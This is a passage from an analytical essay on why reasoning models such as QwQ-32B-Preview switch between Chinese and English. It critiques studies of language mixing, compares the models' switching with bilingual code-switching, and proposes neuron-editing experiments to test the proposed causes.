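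Wang and colleagues found something similar in other models. They restricted which scripts three of DeepSeek's imitator models could use while reasoning about the knights-and-knaves puzzles. On questions in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, the models did much better when they had to reason in Latin or Chinese script, and they did worst in the question's own script. On the Hindi puzzles, Latin script improved their results by 44% to 115%. Allowing Latin and Chinese script together was no better than allowing one of them, which we wouldn't expect if switching between strong languages were itself an advantage.

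*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines methods that remove language-specific information from a model's internal states, supposedly to free its reasoning from any one language. Just asking the question in a language with more training data raised accuracy by a similar amount, though the model then also answered in that language. A higher score may therefore mean only that the model is working in a language it handles better.

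### Allowing some switches and blocking others

Forbidding all English treats every switch alike, although some may help and others may do harm. Li and colleagues therefore tested switches one at a time, letting the model finish its answer once with the switch and once without it. They labelled a switch beneficial if only the answer with it was correct, harmful if only the answer without it was correct, and neutral if the result was the same either way. They also added artificial switches where both languages were fairly probable.

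In the gaokao data, about 76% of switches were neutral, meaning they made no difference to the result, while 14% were beneficial and 10% were harmful. Some of these labels must be due to chance. Under greedy decoding, changing one word can alter everything that follows, so a problem the model only sometimes gets right may come out differently after any small change. Replacing a Chinese word with a Chinese synonym would show how often this happens, but Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

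They next trained a probe, a small network, to predict the label from the model's internal activations, the direction of the switch, whether the switch was natural or artificial, and the language entropy at that point. During a new answer, the probe could block a natural switch that it classed as harmful or force one that it classed as beneficial. In tests on problems it hadn't been trained on, accuracy rose by 1.62 ± 1.01 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.92 ± 2.12 on the gaokao problems. The ± figures are standard deviations over five random divisions of the problems into training and test sets.

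These gains amount to very few problems. Each test set held a fifth of the data, which is 100 problems from MATH500 and about 24 from the gaokao, so the average gain was between one and two problems on MATH500 and less than one on the gaokao. The five divisions reuse the same problems, so their results are not independent.

A more serious difficulty is that the probe's accuracy gains don't match the quality of its decisions about switches. Li and colleagues measured that quality with a utility score, which adds a point for each helpful decision, subtracts one for each damaging decision and averages over all the switches. On the gaokao test problems, the average utility was 0.00014 ± 0.0040, which is close to zero. A probe trained on MATH500 had a slightly negative utility on the gaokao problems, yet accuracy there still rose by 2.12 points. If the probe couldn't distinguish good switches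 from bad ones, something else must have produced the gain, and chance is an obvious candidate. Comparing the probe with random interventions made equally often would help to settle this.

The MATH500 result is more convincing, with a utility of 0.0056 ± 0.0029. It suggests that the model's activations contain some information about whether a switch will help. Even if a probe can learn this information, the model may not use it when it switches on its own.

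### Other results on whether mixing helps

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Logic-RL*, that language mixing "significantly decreases reasoning ability". They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 English knights-and-knaves puzzles, and its average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%. Chinese words gradually appeared in its English answers during training, but answers that contained certain words from other languages generally earned lower rewards.

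This doesn't follow, because the puzzles differed in difficulty. In an invented example, a model mixes languages in 10 of 100 answers to easy puzzles and in 50 of 100 answers to hard ones. Its mixed answers are correct more often than its other answers on both the easy puzzles (92% against 90%) and the hard ones (35% against 30%). But only about 45% of all its mixed answers are correct, compared with 69% of the others, because most of the mixed answers are to hard puzzles. Xie and colleagues found that answers containing "recheck" also scored lower, which they explained as a sign that the model was uncertain. Foreign words could also be a sign of uncertainty.

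Li and colleagues dismiss Logic-RL because it used a smaller model and a single set of puzzles. But their evidence that mixed answers earn more reward comes from a model about a fifth the size of Logic-RL's. Neither study shows how a switch affected the answer that contained it. In both, mixing increased during training, and in Logic-RL it increased even though mixed answers did worse on average.

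Mixing languages can be useful when people design it. Son, Yang and colleagues, in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, trained models to answer Korean questions by reasoning mainly in English, keeping Korean where translation might distort the meaning. This worked better than training them to reason in one language. The mixing had a clear purpose, but that purpose came from the researchers who designed the training method.

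Varying the language between answers may also help. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen chat model on mathematics by having it answer each question five times, once with the language left open and four times in randomly chosen languages. It averaged 56.6% over four multilingual tests, compared with 54.2% for a version that answered only in English during training. Using different languages may have led to different methods. But the study compared whole answers, so it isn't evidence that switching language within an answer helps.

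To count as "strategic", Li and colleagues' word, the model's switches should help more often than switches at other suitable points would. Their labels cover both natural and artificial switches, so they could be used to test this. If the natural switches were more often beneficial and less often harmful, the model would have some skill in choosing when to switch. Li and colleagues don't publish that comparison, and after the gaokao results they describe the model's own mixing habits as "suboptimal". On present evidence, QwQ-32B-Preview probably gains something from having English available in Chinese mathematics, but the experiments haven't shown that its switching is strategic.

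## Does the likeness explain anything

People and models could be alike in how they switch languages in four ways, each of which would tell us more about the models than the one before:

1. Their switches look alike. For example, both put English nouns into Chinese sentences.
2. The same variables predict their switches. For example, both switch more often where the Chinese word is hard to predict.
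3. Their switches serve the same function, such as making up for weakness in one language.
4. The same kind of mechanism produces their switches.

We could explain a model's switch by what happens in a bilingual person only if the two shared a mechanism, and the other likenesses could exist without one. For example, someone who copies out a bilingual friend's diary switches language at exactly the same words as the friend did. The friend may have switched to English because an idea was hard to express in Chinese, but the person copying never had trouble finding a word.

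### Levels of explanation

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to study anything that processes information. The computational level covers which problem it solves, the algorithmic level the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level the physical parts that carry them out. One of his examples was a cash register, which has to reach the same total whatever order the items come in. A shopper adding the prices in her head solves the same problem, but unlike the register, she may round each price and correct the total at the end.

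Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply this scheme to language models and recommend starting with the training objective, because developers choose it and know exactly what it is. At this level, bilingual speakers and reasoning models have rather different problems. A speaker has to get an idea across to a listener in real time, while a model learns first to predict text and later to reach correct answers. Precise wording may help with both, but nothing in a reward for correct answers corresponds to a listener.

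Sharing a mechanism would make bilingual people and models alike at the algorithmic level, where models are harder to study. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that we understand very well what a language model runs on, but not the procedure behind its decisions. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a researcher who can't interpret a network's internal states can only call its vectors the representations and its ordinary operation the algorithm. That description would fit whether or not the model switched languages for the reasons people do.

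Ku and colleagues also describe a likeness that is weak evidence of a shared cause. When researchers repeatedly ask people or GPT-4 for the probability of the same event, the answers vary most if their average is near the middle of the scale. This could reflect a shared way of judging, but the scale itself may be partly responsible. Estimates that average 2% can't vary much, because none of them can be below zero. English nouns in Chinese sentences may be a similar case. They fit in with little grammatical adjustment, so people and models might both favour them, whatever caused the switch.

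### The argument for a shared cause

Low accessibility, meaning that a known word is slow or hard to find, is a good candidate for a shared cause. The argument would go as follows:

1. Models switch languages at the same kinds of place as people.
2. In people, low accessibility causes switches at those places.
3. Models have a state that plays the same role.
4. That state causes the models' switches.

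Li and colleagues think that QwQ-32B-Preview's switches, especially its short insertions and technical terms, mirror common behaviour among multilingual people. Some details support this. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel found that most of the English words at people's switch points were nouns, in both writing and speech, and "Pythagorean identity" and "polynomial long division" are noun phrases too. The linguist Aravind Joshi proposed in 1982 that people don't switch for a pronoun, preposition or conjunction alone, only for a longer phrase that contains one. The polar coordinates trace seems to follow this rule, because the English words "which" and "since" each begin an English clause there.

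However, mathematical writing is full of nouns, so even random switches would often fall on them. Comparing the switch points with similar places where the model stayed in Chinese would control for this. The tasks would still differ, because the human evidence comes mostly from forum posts, conversation and picture naming. We don't know where Chinese-English bilinguals would switch while converting (0, 3) to polar coordinates on paper. Researchers could find out by asking a group of them to write out their working.

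The Basque picture-naming experiments are the best support for the second premise, because the researchers measured how quickly each person found each word before offering a choice of language. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel also cite studies in which bilinguals spoke more slowly just before a switch. We would expect this if they were struggling to find a word, although the slower speech may also help listeners prepare for the switch.

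Bhattacharya and van Schijndel's own results are harder to reconcile with low accessibility. The English words were even less predictable than their Chinese equivalents. In their speech data, after allowing for the Chinese word's surprisal and length, people were also more likely to switch where that word was common, even though common words should be easy to find.

A defender can reply that general frequency and predictability are poor guides to what a particular person finds easy. This is reasonable, but the Basque researchers measured accessibility without changing it, so something else could have affected both naming speed and choice of language. Low accessibility is probably one of several causes of switching, so an argument based on it could explain only some of the models' switches, even if the rest of it were correct.

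**A similar state in models.** Under greedy decoding, a model switches into English only when the English token is more probable than the best Chinese one. If low accessibility meant no more than this, it would be true of every switch by definition and would explain none of them. For it to explain a switch, researchers must be able to measure it without looking at the switch.

Some outputs seem to be harder for a model than others and to lead to more errors, even though it produces every token at the same speed. Ku and colleagues summarise work by McCoy and colleagues (2024), who asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. When GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher, it got 51% right if the answer was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely sequence of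 words. Psychologists use errors as well as delays to study difficulty in people.

Counting letters is very different from choosing a mathematical term, and GPT-4 was not a reasoning model. But a researcher could test QwQ-32B-Preview on Chinese terms in a similar way, by giving it definitions in Chinese, telling it not to use English, and counting how often it produced the wrong term.

Whether such a state would play the same role depends on why accessibility matters in people. If people switch to avoid a delay, a model has no equivalent reason to switch. If they instead say whichever competing word is strongest, a strong English word could also displace a weak Chinese one in a model, and the time people save would be a side effect.

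**The cause in models.** None of the experiments on reasoning models changed the accessibility of a word and then counted switches. Forcing or barring a language changes what the model writes, whatever state led up to it. Nie and colleagues came closer when they switched off neurons in the chat model Llama3-8B. They scored each neuron *v* by how much it raised the log probability of the token *w* that began the wrong language:

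importance(*v*) = log *P*(*w* with *v*) − log *P*(*w* without *v*)

The researchers tried three ways of choosing 100 neurons to switch off. Switching off those that most often ranked as important left the share of lines in the right language at about 36%. Switching off those with the highest total scores raised it to 67%, and switching off those whose scores were much lower in the multilingual version of the model raised it to 78%. The choice of neurons mattered, so the improvement didn't come from damaging just any 100 of them.

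But these neurons may simply favour English. Nie and colleagues selected them for their effect on the wrong-language token, and that effect doesn't show that the model had trouble with the right word. Applying the same method to neurons that support a particular Chinese word would directly test the fourth premise.

### Switches copied from human text

A model might also switch where people do because it learned from text in which people had switched. If those writers switched at Chinese words that were hard to predict, the model would tend to do the same, even though the causes operated only in the writers. The same variables would then predict switching in people and models without any shared mechanism.

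Li and colleagues accept that models may learn some switching this way, but they say that natural code-switching is rare in training text because it is much more common in speech. However, in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined two large collections of web documents used for training and found switches to English in just over half of the Chinese documents, but switches to Chinese in only 0.4% of the English ones.

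QwQ-32B-Preview's language mixing has the same imbalance, which existed before any reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B, trained only to predict text, switched languages in some of its answers to the Chinese problems but none of its answers to the English ones.

Names such as "Microsoft" inflate the count of mixed documents, and about a quarter of the apparent switches in the Chinese collection were nonsense or detection errors. The Qwen team may also have used different text. Still, copying is a good explanation for the direction of the switches. It explains their number less well, because the share of mixed answers rose so much in the model trained with RLVR. That training may have strengthened a habit the model had already copied.

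It also explains single English words better than long stretches of English. Only about 3% of the switches in the Chinese documents were whole sentences. A model could easily have learned to write "Cauchy" in Chinese text from documents like these, but they contain few examples of a writer who gets stuck while writing in Chinese and continues in English.

If copying is the cause, the model should use English for terms that Chinese writers usually put in English, even when it can easily produce the Chinese term. It should also copy the form of people's switches. Many writers give a translation in brackets, as in "Spring Couplet (贴春联)", one of Wang, Li and colleagues' examples from an English document. A writer who adds a translation has already found the first word, so low accessibility wouldn't lead us to expect such pairs in a model's traces.

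Removing mixed documents from the training data could separate the two explanations further. Wang, Li and colleagues trained small models on 100 times as much English as Chinese. For one model, they replaced every mixed document with one that had no switches. This model predicted Chinese text less well than a control model did, with a perplexity of 66.0 instead of 40.5. Its average accuracy on two Chinese tests was also lower, at 32.8% instead of 37.9%.

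These tests measured how good the models' Chinese was, not where they switched languages. Suppose someone trained both models further until they could reason. If models copy their switches from training text, the model that had seen no mixed text should switch less. If low accessibility causes switching, that model should switch more, because its Chinese is worse. But both effects could occur and partly cancel out.

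In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a method that allows more control. They took 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese text and had a language model make a second version with switches inserted. A researcher could similarly choose half of a list of mathematical terms at random and replace those terms with English in Chinese text. If a model trained on that text switched mainly for those terms, copying would be the obvious explanation, because the terms were chosen at random.

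Rooryck and colleagues also found that training on mixed text made the models' internal representations of equivalent sentences more similar, and that this effect survived later training on documents in one language. Switching habits might survive too, which could help explain how they return in a reasoning model after a training stage that mostly suppresses them.

### More English text, or fewer tokens

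Models may also prefer English for technical terms because so much technical writing is in English. This is easy to confuse with low accessibility, since frequent use also makes words accessible to people. Low accessibility would make a model switch because the Chinese word is weak, but a strong link between English and the subject would make it switch even when the Chinese term is easy. "Positive x-axis" may be an example, since QwQ-32B-Preview wrote it in both languages in the same trace.

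Reinforcement learning could strengthen this preference. Lin and Jurgens found that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the reasoning was mainly in English as when it was mainly in the prompt's language, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 61%. If reasoning in English does lead to more correct answers, rewarding correct answers will reinforce it, whether or not a word is hard to find. But the figure comes from languages such as Hindi and Yoruba, in which the models are probably much weaker than QwQ-32B-Preview is in Chinese.

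Another possible advantage of English is that it sometimes takes fewer tokens, as "undefined" does. If this explains the switches, they should depend on how the developers divided words into tokens. Giving 无意义 a single token should then make "undefined" less common in Chinese traces, even though neither word's meaning had changed.

There is little reason to think the saving matters much. Even if every English token in the model's answers to Chinese MATH500 problems replaced two Chinese ones, switching would save only about 90 tokens in an average answer of about 2,100. English isn't always shorter. On the gaokao problems, answers averaged 1,517 tokens for Chinese prompts and 2,474 for English ones. A reward for correctness alone also doesn't favor short answers, unless a long trace would hit the length limit.

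Li and colleagues' probe can't settle the question, because they used answer length to train it. They treated a switch as more likely to be beneficial if the answer without the switch was much longer.

Chinese students switched languages more often at longer Chinese words, perhaps because those take more effort to type. If token counts predicted a model's switches, people and models would share something like a length effect, but for different reasons, since models don't type.

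### Three views of the models' switches

Li and colleagues are the most confident that models resemble people. Their paper opens with a drawing in which a Chinese speaker and an English speaker both fail to solve a problem, and a robot that mixes the two languages succeeds. They conclude that mixing is a "deliberate strategy", so they are claiming that it serves the same function in models as in people. They also write that the patterns reveal specific mechanisms by which mixing may help, but they found those patterns by reading finished text, which can't reveal a mechanism.

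Nie and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view. They describe code-switching as natural and usually intentional, and language confusion as an error that comes from "model failures rather than communicative intent". Even so, they expect some methods from research on bilinguals to work on models. They took the idea of studying the exact point of a switch from that research, and they replaced the first wrong-language token partly because, in people, the choice at that point strongly influences the language that follows.

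Lin and Jurgens find a partial likeness between language switching in people and in models. Models often mix languages that people would seldom combine, such as Arabic and Chinese, but their switches into better-supported languages resemble the way people compensate for a weaker language. Lin and Jurgens call the mechanism poorly understood and don't claim that people and models share one. Their evidence about function is also limited because it comes from another model's descriptions of the traces. Even if a description such as "this switch translates the question" fits the text, it doesn't show that the model switched in order to translate.

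Much of the disagreement comes from studying different things. Nie and colleagues studied a chat model's replies, where a Korean user who gets English has received a bad answer whatever the cause. Li and colleagues studied reasoning that nobody needs to read and judged it by whether the final answer was correct. A switch the user doesn't want can still help solve the problem, so calling switches "unintended" doesn't contradict calling them "useful". Lin and Jurgens covered many more languages, including some that the models handle badly, where switching to English can help more.

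Li and Nie and their colleagues disagree about intention, but neither group measured it. The contrast with people is also less sharp than either paper suggests, because bilinguals report that some of their switches are unintended. It would be useful to run Nie and colleagues' layer analysis at the points where QwQ-32B-Preview switches. If English stayed ahead in the last layers there too, a late failure to change to Chinese could cause switches that sometimes help. Both papers would then be partly right about the same behaviour.

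### A test of the cause

The best way to test the argument would be to repeat Calvillo and colleagues' matched comparison on reasoning traces, then change how accessible particular words are inside the model. The researcher would translate each English word into Chinese and pair the translation with a Chinese word that QwQ-32B-Preview had used without switching. The two words should be the same part of speech and come equally far into a trace and equally far from any earlier English. The researcher should leave out names and repeated English phrases.

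The measured effect of surprisal depends heavily on how the comparison words are matched. In one analysis of the forum posts, Bhattacharya and van Schijndel compared the words at switches with randomly chosen words. Frequency had a coefficient of 0.89, while surprisal had one of 0.02. Random words include many like the particle 的, which is extremely common but which nobody would replace with an English word, so frequency alone separates the two groups very well. In Calvillo and colleagues' matched pairs, surprisal had a clear effect even after they controlled for frequency.

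To measure how accessible each Chinese word is, the researcher would record its probability in several other sentences that call for it, with English not allowed. They would also record how often Chinese writers use the English term, how common that term is in English mathematics, and how many tokens each version takes. If low accessibility still predicted switching with these factors held constant, the result would be hard to account for with the rival explanations.

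The next step would be to change the suspected cause. Suppose the words the model switched away from have an average probability of 30% in the all-Chinese sentences, and the matched words have 60% (these numbers are invented). The researcher could use Nie and colleagues' importance score to find neurons that support each weak word, and strengthen them until the word's probability in those sentences reached 60%. They would then allow English again at the original switch points and see which language the model chose.

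The boost has to stop at 60%, because a large enough boost to any Chinese word would remove the English one. If low accessibility caused the switches, most should disappear once the weak words are as accessible as the matched ones. If English was more likely because Chinese writers use the English term, or because English dominates mathematics, many switches should remain. A few would probably disappear in either case because the two languages had been almost equally likely.

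The researcher could also make the reverse change and weaken the matched words to 30%. If low accessibility is enough to cause a switch, the model should begin to switch at some of them. If it instead uses a Chinese paraphrase, as people sometimes do when they can't remember a word, then a switch also requires something else that favours English.

The researcher would need to strengthen some unrelated neurons by the same amount as a control, and to check that each edit had changed the intended state. The check is needed because an edit can improve the output without making the internal change that was supposed to cause the improvement. Nie and colleagues' edit raised the share of Turkish lines in answers to Turkish prompts from 37.6% to 57.3%, but the total probability of the Turkish tokens among the top ten fell from 29.5% to 23.5%. Strengthening one Chinese word may also affect other words,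 because a neuron rarely supports only one.

Even a clear result would show only what happens in the model, but the same kind of experiment is possible with people. Spanish-Basque bilinguals could practise the Basque names for a random half of a set of pictures until they produced them as quickly as the Spanish names, then name all the pictures in whichever language they liked. If they switched to Spanish less often for the practised words, and the model switched less often for the strengthened ones, that would be good evidence that the same kind of cause operates in both.
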